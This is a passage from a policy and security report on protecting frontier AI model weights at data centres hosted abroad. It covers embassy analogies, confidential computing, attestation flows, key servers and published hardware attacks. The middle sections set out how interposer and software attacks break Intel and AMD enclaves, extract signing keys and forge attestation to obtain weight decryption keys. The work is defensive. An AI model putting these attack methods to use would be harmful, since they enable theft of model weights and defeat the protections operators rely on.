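A developer could not obtain this protection simply by calling its data centre an embassy. The convention covers premises that a state uses for the purposes of its mission, such as representing its government, negotiating and reporting on local conditions. Its list of purposes is not exhaustive, but running a company's AI models would be hard to justify as one of them. The host can insist that a mission stay within a reasonable and normal size, and the mission needs the host's express consent to open offices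 outside its main locality. The diplomatic bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, which would rule out a commercial shipment of chips. The host can also expel any member of a mission without giving a reason, and could remove custodians faster than the home state could replace them. The host could still grant a data facility some immunity by separate agreement, making it a data embassy.

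The convention is also much better at preventing open entry than covert access. The Soviets did not have to break into the embassy to bug it, because they had access to its typewriters in customs and its concrete in their own factories. The convention does not help either when a host no longer cares about the consequences of breaking it. In 1979 Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran with their government's support, and Iranians later pieced together documents that the staff had shredded. A data centre that can erase its encryption keys instantly would be better prepared for such a seizure than an embassy that has to destroy paper documents.

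### How far the comparison holds

A data centre may be harder to protect than an embassy, mainly because of its size. An embassy's most sensitive work fits into a few rooms, and the people in them can keep working through a power cut. A large data centre needs hundreds of megawatts of power and a great deal of cooling, employs thousands of contractors during construction and replaces hardware every week. The NSA took months to prepare for GUNMAN, which was a single exchange of equipment. A data centre's operator would have to handle spare parts with similar care for as long as the site held weights.

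A breach also has different consequences at an embassy than at a weight enclave. The typewriter bugs gave the Soviets a few documents at a time, and removing the bugs stopped the leak. By the time anyone discovers that a model's weights have been stolen, it is too late to prevent the loss, so an embassy can keep working despite a level of leakage that would defeat the purpose of a weight enclave.

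Other differences favour the data centre. Diplomats have to discuss, type and share secrets, which microphones and typewriter bugs can capture. Nobody needs to read a model's weights, so the operator can keep them encrypted on the drives and limit how fast anything leaves the enclave. The developer can also choose its host country. The United States needed an embassy in Moscow, where its main opponent was one of the world's best intelligence services, but no American company has to put its weights there. The Moscow cases show what a hostile and very capable host can do, but they are a poor guide to the risk in a country such as Britain.

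Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. The $370 million for the Moscow embassy is just over 1 percent of the $30 billion planned for Stargate UAE. Delay could matter more, since companies go abroad mainly to open sooner. The embassy was ready five and a half years after Congress approved its reconstruction in October 1994. That included two years of design and the removal of several storeys, so securing a data centre would probably take less time. Cushman & Wakefield says a secure room usually takes 12 to 24 months or longer to plan, build and accredit. A developer could do some of this work while local firms built the rest of the campus, or assemble sealed rooms at home and ship them.

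Supervision would be manageable if the secure enclave were small. At the Soviet ratio of 30 watchers to 100 workers, a campus with 5,000 construction workers would need 1,500 watchers. If only 300 of those workers were building the enclave, 90 would be enough. But every processor used to train a large model must hold part of the weights, so the enclave could take up most of the campus. The operator could limit embassy-style precautions to a few components only if the weights stayed encrypted everywhere outside the chips.

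## How encrypted hardware can hide weights from whoever runs the building

A developer that keeps its weights encrypted everywhere outside the chips has much less to fear from local technicians, customs officers and police searches. Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a drive or sent over a cable. But a chip cannot compute with encrypted weights at any useful speed, so they have to be decrypted whenever the model runs. Confidential computing is a set of hardware features meant to protect the weights while they are decrypted, even from the people who own and run the machines.

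### Why the weights must be readable

To answer a prompt, an AI chip multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the model's weights, and it needs the unencrypted weights to do so. Homomorphic encryption, a way to compute on encrypted numbers, is not yet practical for large AI models, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025).

On an ordinary server, an administrator can read anything in memory through the hypervisor, the program that divides a physical server into several virtual machines. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The processor encrypts a protected virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor never receives, and blocks attempts to read that memory from outside. Early TEEs had little memory and needed specially written software, as MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* explains.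 Newer ones protect a whole virtual machine, so developers can run their existing programs inside.

The processor can also sign a statement of what software the protected machine has loaded. With this attestation, a developer in California can check the software on a server in Abu Dhabi without relying on what anyone at the site says.

### One set of weights, step by step

Suppose an American developer wants to run a model at a site abroad. The steps below follow NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, except that the key server is in the United States instead of on the premises where the model runs.

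At home, the developer encrypts the weights and builds the virtual machine that will load them. It also writes a policy listing the software and hardware that may receive the key. At this stage it has to trust only its own staff and build tools. But if someone alters the virtual machine's software before the developer signs it, the altered version will pass attestation and can send out the decrypted weights. Several parties can guard against this by building the software separately from the same source code and comparing the results.

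The encrypted weights then travel abroad, on drives if the developer follows the SL5 draft. As long as the key stays at home, the developer does not have to trust the couriers or customs officers. They can still copy the drives and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption. But a model loses value as better ones appear, so a copy that takes ten years to decrypt would probably be worth little.

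The operator's staff switch on a server and start the virtual machine. Each of the server's AI chips, or graphics processing units (GPUs), erases its memory, checks that NVIDIA has signed its firmware (its built-in software), and blocks outside access to the memory it will use. Attestation should reveal if the operator has started the wrong program or left the protection off. The developer still has to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, because their hardware does the checking.

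The key server now sends the virtual machine a random number, which the reply must include so that nobody can reuse an old reply. The processor signs a report on the software in the virtual machine. The GPU signs a report on its own firmware and settings, with a private key that NVIDIA burned into the chip during manufacture. A certificate from NVIDIA confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and Intel or AMD vouches for the processor in the same way. An impostor machine with stolen private keys could receive the key to the weights, so the arrangement depends on how well the chips and their makers protect those private keys.

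The key server compares the reports with its list of approved values. If everything matches, it encrypts the key to the weights so that only that virtual machine can open it, and sends it abroad. The developer has to trust everyone who can change the list. It also relies on NVIDIA for the reference values that identify correct firmware, and to say which chips' certificates are no longer valid. Intel says its attestation service can check GPU reports locally but still gets the reference values from NVIDIA.

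When a developer finds a security flaw in its own program, it has to remove that version from the list at once. Otherwise an attacker could start the old version, let it pass attestation and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw.

Finally, the virtual machine decrypts the weights inside the processor's protected memory. It encrypts them again with a temporary key shared with the GPU and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them into its own memory. The developer has to trust all the code inside the virtual machine, because a bug there could leak the weights however good the hardware is. A large model also needs several GPUs that constantly exchange data, so the links between them need encryption too.

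### Where to keep the key server

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places for the key server. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key service, but at a site abroad this could put the key within reach of the provider's local staff. A thief who took over the developer's cloud account could also change the policy for releasing the key. A developer can avoid both problems by running the key server on its own machine, which can be in the home state. It can also run the key server inside the same TEE as the model, so that the key never leaves the protected area.

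RAND's benchmarks for SL4 and SL5 call for keys that stay isolated in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which Pattern Labs and Anthropic take to mean that a key never leaves the TEE that created it. This has a serious drawback abroad, because a site that holds its own key can restart the model without approval from home. A developer might get most of the benefits of both isolation and home control by running the home key server in a TEE that releases keys only to an attested TEE abroad. The key would still leave the machine that created it, so this may not fully satisfy RAND's rule.

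For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline except when a machine needs to decrypt the weights.

The SL5 draft's air gap complicates the link home. The key server would have to be on the same isolated network as the site, connected through the draft's paired encryption devices. A signed report and a 256-bit key are tiny compared with the outbound limit, so the traffic is not a problem. But someone would have to carry NVIDIA's latest reference values and list of revoked certificates across the air gap, and NVIDIA warns that local checks can rely on stale data.

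### What NVIDIA encrypts and what it only isolates

NVIDIA introduced confidential computing in its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100, and extended it in its Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the design, which requires a server processor with its own TEE, either Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV.

The virtual machine in the processor's TEE sets up the GPU and handles the weights before the GPU receives them, so an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can also defeat the GPU's protection. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists several flaws that researchers have found in both TDX and SEV, and stresses the need for prompt updates.

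| Where the weights or related data are | Hopper | Blackwell B200 and B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Drives | Encrypted by the developer | Encrypted by the developer |
| Processor's memory | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Link between processor and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU's memory | Readable, but isolated | Readable, but isolated |
| NVLink, the fast link between GPUs in a server | Not encrypted | Encrypted, for up to eight GPUs |
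| Network to other servers | Software must encrypt the data first | Software must encrypt the data first |

The GPU's memory is the most important entry in the table, because the weights stay there for as long as the model runs. Hardware firewalls block requests from the server's processor, other GPUs and the maintenance controller, so an administrator cannot read the memory by normal means. NVIDIA describes the H100's memory as "secure against everyday physical attack tools" but says it is not encrypted, so someone who managed to read the memory chips directly would get the weights.

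*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) reports that Blackwell GPUs also leave their memory unencrypted, because a GPU rereads the weights on every pass through the model and encryption would slow it down too much. The Blackwell benchmark paper discussed below says instead that weights remain encrypted in GPU memory, but NVIDIA's own documents do not support that claim for the large data centre chips. In its release notes, NVIDIA (2025) mentions encrypted traffic to external memory for the RTX PRO 6000, a smaller server card, but not for the B200. A developer should therefore assume that a B200's memory holds readable weights.

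Outsiders cannot fully check how well the isolation works. Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the H100's design by intercepting messages between its parts and comparing them with NVIDIA's patents. Because the firmware is secret, they could not tell for certain which of two security processors inside the GPU sets up the protected mode. They reported several security findings to NVIDIA. A developer that relies on this hardware has to trust NVIDIA's engineering as well as its honesty.

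The largest models may not fit within the limit of eight GPUs. Eight B200s have about 1.46 terabytes of usable memory, slightly less than Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes, so a model of that size would have to be split between servers. Confidential mode blocks the usual direct transfers between a GPU and the network, so the data has to take a slower route through the processors. Many large Blackwell installations instead use racks of 72 GPUs with NVIDIA's own Grace processor, which does not meet the design's requirement for an Intel or AMD chip. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises protection for a whole rack with the next generation, Vera Rubin, but in May 2026 Red Hat (2026) still listed support for Rubin as a future feature.

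### The cost in speed

Developers would be reluctant to use confidential computing if it made a data centre much slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, June 2026) has the most detailed public measurements for Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid, who work at the company Confidential.ai, used a single server with two Intel processors and eight B200s. They ran each test with the protection on and then off, using the same disks and GPUs.

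| Work | GPUs | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Answering prompts with MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 4 | 1.5% less output |
| The same | 8 | About 3% less output |
| The same, with short answers of 256 tokens | 8 | 14% less output |
| Answering prompts with Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | 1 | Usually about 1% less output |
| Answering prompts with Qwen3-8B, standard software | 1 | 34–39% less output |
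| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% more time per step |
| The same with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% more time per step |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter model of a different design | 8 | 11% more time per step |

The GPUs calculate as fast as they do without encryption, and nearly all of the delay comes from communication. Encryption adds about 12 microseconds each time the processor gives a GPU a task. In one test with standard software, the processor issued about 185 tasks for each step of the model's answer, which adds roughly 2.2 milliseconds. The step took 6.8 milliseconds instead of 4.5. Software that bundles the tasks together avoids most of this delay.

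Encrypting the links between GPUs reduces their speed by another 10 to 18 percent, and software cannot remove that slowdown. Training slows more than answering prompts does because the GPUs exchange far more data during training.

NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports broadly similar results, with output falling by 1 to 7.5 percent on eight-GPU B300 systems running Qwen3.5-397B. The company advertises 98 percent of normal performance, a 2 percent loss that is near the low end of that range. Jain and colleagues cite older estimates of a 10 to 20 percent delay and think this delay is why most companies still run their models without the protection.

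Even for training, the slowdown looks acceptable at a site abroad. Losing a tenth of the output of a $30 billion cluster like Stargate UAE is like wasting $3 billion. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a one-year delay costs $500 million for each 100 megawatts, or about $5 billion for a gigawatt site. A developer could therefore accept the slowdown and still gain by building where it can open a year sooner.

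However, developers train frontier models on many thousands of GPUs, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers. Since that traffic has to take the slower route through the processors, the loss in a large training run could be much greater than 13 percent. They also assumed that the hardware was secure and measured only the loss in performance.

### Who uses it

*Confidential Inference Systems*, by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (a security company now called Irregular), is the most relevant design published by a frontier developer. It describes how to hide a model's weights from the company that hosts it, and users' prompts from both the host and the model's developer. The paper gives design principles for running models, but it does not describe how Anthropic runs Claude or cover the links between GPUs.

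Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that encrypting a finished model does little good if readable copies remain elsewhere. For models that need SL4 or SL5, they suggest either training inside a TEE or training on hardened servers and destroying the readable copy afterwards. With the second method, a developer could train at home and send only encrypted weights abroad.

Some companies already use this hardware. According to NVIDIA, users include Apple's Private Cloud Compute and SpaceXAI, which works with Dell to protect its own weights on Blackwell GPUs. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes the AI company's service for running models in a protected virtual machine with a protected GPU. The service is mainly meant to keep customers' prompts secret from the cloud provider and from Cohere itself, according to Cohere's *Security Model*. Such a system can also keep the weights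 from the cloud provider, but its designers may not have planned for a government that wants them.

NVIDIA's guide to running secret models on other people's premises is closer to what an offshore site needs. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* gives a tested example, but on the RTX PRO 6000 rather than the larger GPUs that companies use for frontier models. Developers therefore have good designs to copy, but no public example of a frontier model running this way at a site where the host state might try to steal the weights.

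### What changes at a site abroad

Confidential computing lets people run a data centre without being able to read the weights it holds. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the machines' operator as trusted to keep them running, but not with readable weights, keys or the contents of protected memory. An administrator with full control of the server, or a hacker who has stolen that administrator's password, should find only encrypted data. Reading the weights would take a flaw in the chips or software, help from someone who controls the key server, or a specialised physical attack, which NVIDIA's design does not claim to stop.

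Encrypted hardware removes some of the host state's easiest ways to get the weights. Police can order a local administrator to copy the server's memory, but the copy will be unreadable. A recruited technician can't steal the weights just by logging in. The host would need specialists with laboratory equipment or knowledge of a secret flaw in the hardware, which not every state has. Encrypted hardware therefore helps most against a host with little technical skill, unless a more capable state helps that host.

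The developer also gains some control over a site it no longer trusts. The temporary keys disappear when a virtual machine shuts down or a GPU resets, so after a power cut each server has to request the key from the home state again. If the host has seized the building in the meantime, the developer can refuse, which would leave the host with working chips and encrypted drives.

Refusing to release a key does not stop a model that is already running. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically happening once, when the system starts, so a host that seized a running site could keep using the model for as long as the power stayed on. The developer can reduce this risk by programming the virtual machine to accept only requests signed in the developer's home country, and to erase the weights from memory unless it receives new permission every few hours. If the host cut the connection to block a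 shutdown order, the permission would still expire and the machine would erase the weights.

Such a timer would also let the host shut down the model at any time by cutting the cable. A longer interval would make accidental shutdowns rarer but give a hostile host more time with the machines while they were running. For a covered model, a developer should probably set the interval in hours rather than days, because it can restart a model after an accidental shutdown but cannot get stolen weights back.

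## What hardware protection leaves open when the attacker holds the machines

Encrypted memory, attestation and expiring permissions all depend on chips that keep working as designed while a hostile specialist handles them. The argument that SL5 is impossible abroad includes the premise that no hardware now available can withstand such handling by a top-tier attacker. Chipmakers' statements and attacks published in 2025 and 2026 support much of that premise, but more strongly for covert access than for open seizure.

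### What chipmakers leave out

TEEs mainly defend against hostile software. Because they encrypt the server's memory, they also stop some physical attacks, such as pulling out a memory module and reading it in a laboratory. But Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud* that Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against active tampering, in which someone attaches a device to a machine while it runs.

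Both companies kept to this position when researchers showed them attacks that worked. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that such attacks remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fix because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP".

NVIDIA's protection builds on Intel's or AMD's and inherits their assumptions. According to Gu and colleagues, it should withstand an attacker who taps the link between processor and GPU, loads different firmware or removes the GPU from the server. It does not cover an attacker who opens the chip package to probe the memory or wiring inside. Gu and colleagues consider such probing difficult and likely to destroy the chip, but the risk of losing a chip would deter a state with a hundred spare GPUs less than it would a thief with one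 stolen GPU.

When a chip maker excludes an attack, it promises no protection against it and may not fix what researchers find, but the exclusion does not prove that the attack works. Makers sometimes issue fixes anyway. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) describes a physical attack that might let someone run their own code on the processor's security chip. AMD called the attack out of scope but still issued updates because new firmware could address it. However, the most damaging attacks exploit the circuits that encrypt memory, which firmware cannot change.

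### Attacks through the memory slots

Four published attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. DDR4 and DDR5 are the previous and current generations of server memory, and SGX is an older Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines.

| Attack | Disclosed | Memory | Protection attacked | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
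| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | About $50 | Secrets from protected memory |
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Under $1,000 | Intel signing key, forged attestation |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Intel signing keys, forged attestation |
| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | On TDX, readable memory and forged attestation |

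Earlier researchers had estimated that such equipment cost around $170,000, but Chuang, Seto and colleagues built theirs for *TEE.fail* from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, gives attack times of under 45 minutes for WireTap and about 15 minutes for TEE.fail.

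*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same weakness. Server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address into the same scrambled text. An eavesdropper cannot read that text but can recognise repetitions, and Chuang and colleagues used those repetitions to work out a signing key piece by piece. Intel's earlier version of SGX for personal computers varied the encryption with every write but could protect only 512 megabytes. Intel gave up the variation to protect up to a terabyte.

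Intel told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption circuits in existing processors. Since servers stay in use for three to six years, a site that installs these processors in 2026 could have the weakness until some time between 2029 and 2032. Sakurai considers waiting for a hardware fix unrealistic.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that makes the memory module discard selected updates, so the processor goes on using old data. The old data still decrypts correctly, and the processor cannot check whether it is current. On Intel TDX, this let the researchers switch a protected virtual machine into a debugging mode, copy its memory in readable form and then restore everything, so that the victim showed no sign of tampering. They demonstrated this only in TDX's default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel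 TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). A stricter optional mode prevents it, so a developer should turn that mode on, but attackers can still forge attestation in both modes.

Earlier devices for attacking DDR5 memory were bulky and had to slow the memory down, which an alert operator might have noticed. The DDRop device runs at full speed, takes minutes to install and needs no second visit during the attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues have published its circuit designs and firmware. They name rogue technicians, tampering in transit and access compelled by a government as ways to get it in place, all of which a host state could use.

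The attacker must also control the server's main software, as Chuang and colleagues did for TEE.fail. Ordinary cloud companies control that software on their own machines. At an SL5 site, however, the developer's rules allow only signed software in the weight enclave, so a host's technician who had a circuit board and 15 minutes with the server would still need a recruited administrator or altered firmware. This makes the attack harder than its price suggests, though a top-tier state would plan for both the physical attack and the software control.

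### Attacks that need no visit

Someone who controls an AMD server's software may be able to break its hardware protection without touching the circuit board. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections* describes Fabricked, an attack that misdirects traffic on the processor's internal network during startup. Fabricked worked every time in the researchers' tests and gave them full access to protected memory. *Mior* (2026) exploits the same network in a different way to read memory or forge attestation. *SKYFALL* recovers protected data from traces left in the processor's cache.

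*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Anyone who has that secret can sign reports as if the chip were running the latest firmware, so updating the chip does not restore trust in it. Milan is an older generation, though, and a new site would not buy it.

AMD can correct some of these flaws with updates, and an operator that controls its own software can keep most attackers from reaching them. The flaws matter abroad mainly because the host needs only one that is unpatched at the right moment. Choosing Intel instead would not solve the problem, since DDRop's most serious results were on Intel's TDX.

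These attacks all target the processor beside the GPU, and none of them reads the GPU's own memory. The weights pass through that processor before they reach the GPU, and the developer relies on it in part to check that the machine is safe.

### Why forged attestation is the greatest danger

A developer's key server may be thousands of kilometres from the site and relies on attestation to decide which machines may have the decryption key for the weights. A host that has extracted the signing key from one genuine processor can set up an ordinary, unprotected machine and sign a false report that this machine is running the developer's approved software inside a TEE. The report includes the key server's random number and has a valid signature, so the server sends the decryption key. The host can then decrypt a copy of the drives, perhaps one it made while they were in customs, and obtain the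 whole model.

The cap on outbound traffic does not stop an attack in which no large file leaves the enclave. Stealing the weights directly from protected memory, by contrast, would mean sending more than a terabyte past the cap or carrying it out of the building.

Chuang and colleagues showed that GPU attestation does not prevent this. They passed NVIDIA's check using their forged Intel reports and an attestation from a GPU in a different computer, while their own programs ran unprotected. Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, describes TEE.fail as defeating the protections of all three chipmakers. It defeated NVIDIA's without breaking the GPU, whose report was genuine, because the software checking the report could not detect that the GPU belonged to another machine.

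An attacker may be able to get the key without forging an attestation report. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that a client can check a legitimate server and then unknowingly encrypt its data for a different, compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. A key server with the same flaw could approve a sound machine and then send the key to one the host has compromised.

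SL5's isolated network gives some protection against forged reports. The key server answers only requests that arrive through the site's paired encryption devices, so a forged report sent from outside the site would never reach it. The host would have to connect its own machine behind those devices, inside the Red Zone, or take over a machine already there. Forgery is useful only for covert theft, while the developer still trusts the site. After an open seizure, the developer will stop releasing keys to the site, whatever its machines report.

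### Proving where a machine is

Standard attestation shows that a chip is genuine and what software is on it, but not which building the chip is in. Researchers and companies responded to the 2025 attacks by trying to add the chip's location to attestation.

Rezabek and colleagues combine the processor's report with one from a trusted platform module, a separate security chip for which the cloud provider issues a certificate. If both reports come from the same machine, a remote user knows that the machine belongs to that provider. In Sakurai's simpler scheme, TEE Anchor, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique number, and a key server rejects any processor without a certificate. The extra check took about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests on Intel processors. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are a similar scheme for its own chips.

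A group of blockchain companies also uses the name Proof of Cloud for a shared register of machines. The Ritual engineer's post describes three planned levels. Only the most basic was running, in which people visit a facility and confirm that particular processors are there. The other two, automatic checks with security chips and continuous monitoring, were not yet running.

An SL5 developer could adopt the same idea without joining anything, because it knows every processor it has installed. If its key server accepts only those processors, a key extracted from a server bought elsewhere won't work, and the host would have to attack a machine that belongs to the site. The host could try this while the server is in customs, but Sakurai notes that the owner can reset an Intel processor's attestation identity on installation, which should make any key stolen earlier useless.

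Hardware protection still depends on whoever guards the building. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a cloud provider will not attack its own machines, because it would lose far more in reputation and future sales if discovered than it could gain. Sakurai's design explicitly does not cover attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines. A host state has no cloud customers to lose, and its officers may be able to enter the building without the provider's consent. A certificate could correctly confirm that a server is in Abu Dhabi without showing who had opened it.

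Who signs the certificates also matters. The host cannot add its own machines to the list if the home-country operator keeps the signing key at home. If a company close to the host government signs the certificates, the developer is relying on the host's own assurances.

The Ritual engineer's post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, as describing its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". That aim is sensible against a routine police request, but it offers little reassurance against an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion when the published equipment costs $159.

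### What the SL5 draft requires of an AI chip

Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips in a weight enclave to protect themselves even if an attacker controls the rest of the server. Their requirements go well beyond what current products offer.

| Feature | Requirement in the draft | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation | The AI chip decides what the server may read, and the server cannot override it | Blackwell depends on the processor's TEE |
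| Links between chips | All traffic encrypted by the hardware | Blackwell encrypts links among up to eight GPUs |
| Tamper protection | Covers computing cores and memory wherever data is unencrypted | Makers exclude physical attacks |
| Code checking | The chip runs only signed code, down to individual operations | Blackwell depends on the processor's TEE |
| Sequences of operations | Approved operations cannot be combined to leak data | No defence in current products |

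A GPU that isolated its own memory and checked its own code would make attacks on the processor, such as DDRop and Mior, much less useful.

Encryption also leaves a gap in the protection of the links between GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined NVIDIA's B300 and found that a customer can check the processor, the GPUs and the general health of the connections between them, but cannot yet verify which software manages the switches or how it has set up their routes. The customer has to trust the server's operator on both points.

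Tamper protection has to cover far more of the chip than it usually does. Many chips have a small, hardened store for keys, but the weights are unencrypted in the computing cores and the main memory, and an attacker who can read them there doesn't need the keys. Jain and colleagues propose scrambling the layout of the weights in GPU memory. This would slow down an attacker who had only a copy of the memory, but a state that also learned how the software arranges the weights could put them back in order.

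The least familiar problem is that a hostile server could run approved programs in a harmful order. A chip may run hundreds of these small programs, each harmless by itself. One might move a block of numbers from one part of memory to another, and another might return a block of results to the server. In the wrong order, they could return a piece of the weights instead. Checking signatures would not reveal this, because every program is genuine.

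### Possible solutions and how ready they are

Thiergart and colleagues see two promising ways to stop harmful sequences of operations. One is for the developer to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these leak nothing, separately or together. This doesn't require a chipmaker's help, but it is more work for the developer, especially if researchers keep changing their programs.

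The other approach is Ascend-CC, a 2024 design for Huawei's Ascend AI chips that does not require the developer to trust the server's processor. The AI chip controls access to its own memory, and its firmware checks that tasks run in an approved order. This would close the gaps that let attacks on the processor threaten the weights. However, Thiergart and colleagues do not credit it with protecting against someone who opens the chip, and it remains a research design. An American developer is unlikely to put frontier weights on Huawei chips, so it would need NVIDIA or another supplier to build something similar.

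*WarpGuard*, a system from NVIDIA researchers (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), can detect when someone replaces one approved GPU program with another or changes how a program runs. The researchers tested it on the Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and similar devices. It depends on the operating system and the GPU's drivers being trustworthy, and a hostile host might control them, so it is only a step towards the draft's requirement.

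The obvious model for protection against physical attacks is the hardware security module, a small computer that banks use to guard cryptographic keys. The strongest versions have a mesh of fine wires around the electronics, and if drilling or cutting breaks a wire, the module erases its keys. This technology is mature for devices that use little power and rarely need repair. An AI server gives off many kilowatts of heat and needs dozens of cables, as well as large pipes or fans for cooling. These require openings in the mesh, which an attacker could target. The server also has parts that fail, and repairing them requires an authorised person to open the mesh.

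False alarms would also add up. If each of 10,000 servers had one every ten years, the site would have nearly three a day. Each would require an inspection and a new request for keys. An operator could tolerate this as long as each false alarm took down only one server and did not stop the whole training run.

Building protection into the chip avoids some of these difficulties. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, they protect sensitive information against sophisticated physical attacks. Amir (2026) reports in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* that the protection covers the back of the silicon, from which laboratories can probe a chip's circuits. AMD makes these chips for equipment in the field, and they are far smaller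 than a data centre GPU. The announcement shows that a large chipmaker is willing to sell physical protection where customers ask for it, which strengthens the case for developers to ask now.

Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable AI chips will be available in time, since customers cannot influence a chip once its design is settled. Suitable chips will almost certainly not be available for a site that opens in 2026 or 2027.

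### Seizure and the race to erase keys

In a seizure, the defenders need the hardware to erase the weights before the attackers can connect anything to it, but they do not need it to withstand months of attack in a laboratory.

Erasing the weights is quick. The drives and the processor's memory are encrypted, so destroying their keys is enough. The GPU's memory is readable and has to be overwritten, but this takes less than a tenth of a second on a B200, which has roughly 180 gigabytes of memory and can write several terabytes per second. Cutting the power also works, a little more slowly. Attackers who want the weights must therefore keep the machines running, and even after they reach the rack, the fastest published attack with an interposer takes several minutes.

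Detecting a breach and deciding to act take up most of the time needed to erase the machines. Suppose intruders need four minutes to get from the outer fence to the racks, and 30 seconds from the Red Zone wall. If sensors in the wall take five seconds to confirm a breach and the machines erase everything within another second, the defenders have 24 seconds to spare. If the system waits for a manager who takes five minutes to answer, the intruders reach the racks before anything is erased, even if the alarm goes off at the fence.

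A host can try to prevent a timely response to tampering by recruiting someone to disable the sensors, or by sending officers with a valid warrant and counting on the staff to hesitate. The system's response should therefore be triggered by events such as an opened rack or the absence of both custodians, not by anyone's judgement of the visitors' intentions. Thiergart and colleagues mention erasure as one possible response to tampering but do not require it. There is a strong case for making it compulsory at a site abroad.

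If the erasure succeeds, the host may still extract the chips' identity keys, but the developer should have cancelled every identity at the site by then. Current hardware could do all this with suitable sensors and software, so the premise that nothing available protects the weights is weak for a seizure.

### Covert access and the chance to rehearse

Covert theft gives most of these advantages to the attacker. The host can buy the same model of server, install the same published firmware and practise in a laboratory until the method works every time. If it ruins fifty machines, nobody at the site will know. It can then wait for a convenient moment, such as a hurried repair. The defenders have to be ready every day and may get no warning from failed attempts.

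Having two custodians watch a technician may not be enough to catch tampering. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that someone could tamper with a memory module during transport. Unless the operator X-rayed the module, it would look like an ordinary spare part to the custodians.

Even so, the host needs a device in a server that handles the weights, control of that server's software, a copy of the encrypted drives and a way to get the key out. Getting the key out is the easiest part, because the key is too small for the outbound cap to delay.

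The developer can make the drives harder to exploit by encrypting them for the journey with a temporary key, having the site re-encrypt the weights with a new key on arrival, and then destroying the temporary key. A copy made in customs would then stay unreadable even if the site's key leaked a year later. The host would instead need a copy of the drives inside the enclave, which it could get only by carrying them out or by seizing the site after obtaining the key. The developer should therefore change the site's key often and erase the old one each time.

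These measures force the host to succeed at more steps, but they don't fix the flaws in the chips. A patient state with skilled engineers and a few recruited employees could probably complete them all with 2026 hardware. University researchers have published the hardest technical part, and SL5 assumes an attacker years ahead of them.

### What the hardware premise rests on

There is good evidence, but no proof, that a host who holds the machines could covertly extract the weights. Published attacks defeat the processor's protection, GPU memory holds the weights in readable form, and no maker of data-centre AI chips promises that they resist physical attack. However, there is no public case of a frontier model being stolen this way from a site run under SL5 rules, and no published test in which specialists with a host's access tried and failed.

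The premise therefore depends on whether the host can get a few undisturbed minutes with the right machine and help from someone who controls its software. Better chips may eventually protect the weights even if the host gets that access. Until then, preventing it depends on the people who open the servers, watch the visitors and administer the software.

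## Home-country operation and agreements with the host

A developer can fill the most sensitive jobs at a foreign site with its own staff from home, which reduces the host state's chances of covert access. The developer's government can also ask the host not to interfere with those staff, and an agreement gives the host reasons not to use the chances that remain. American companies and officials have tried both measures in the Gulf.

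### Layers of home-country operation

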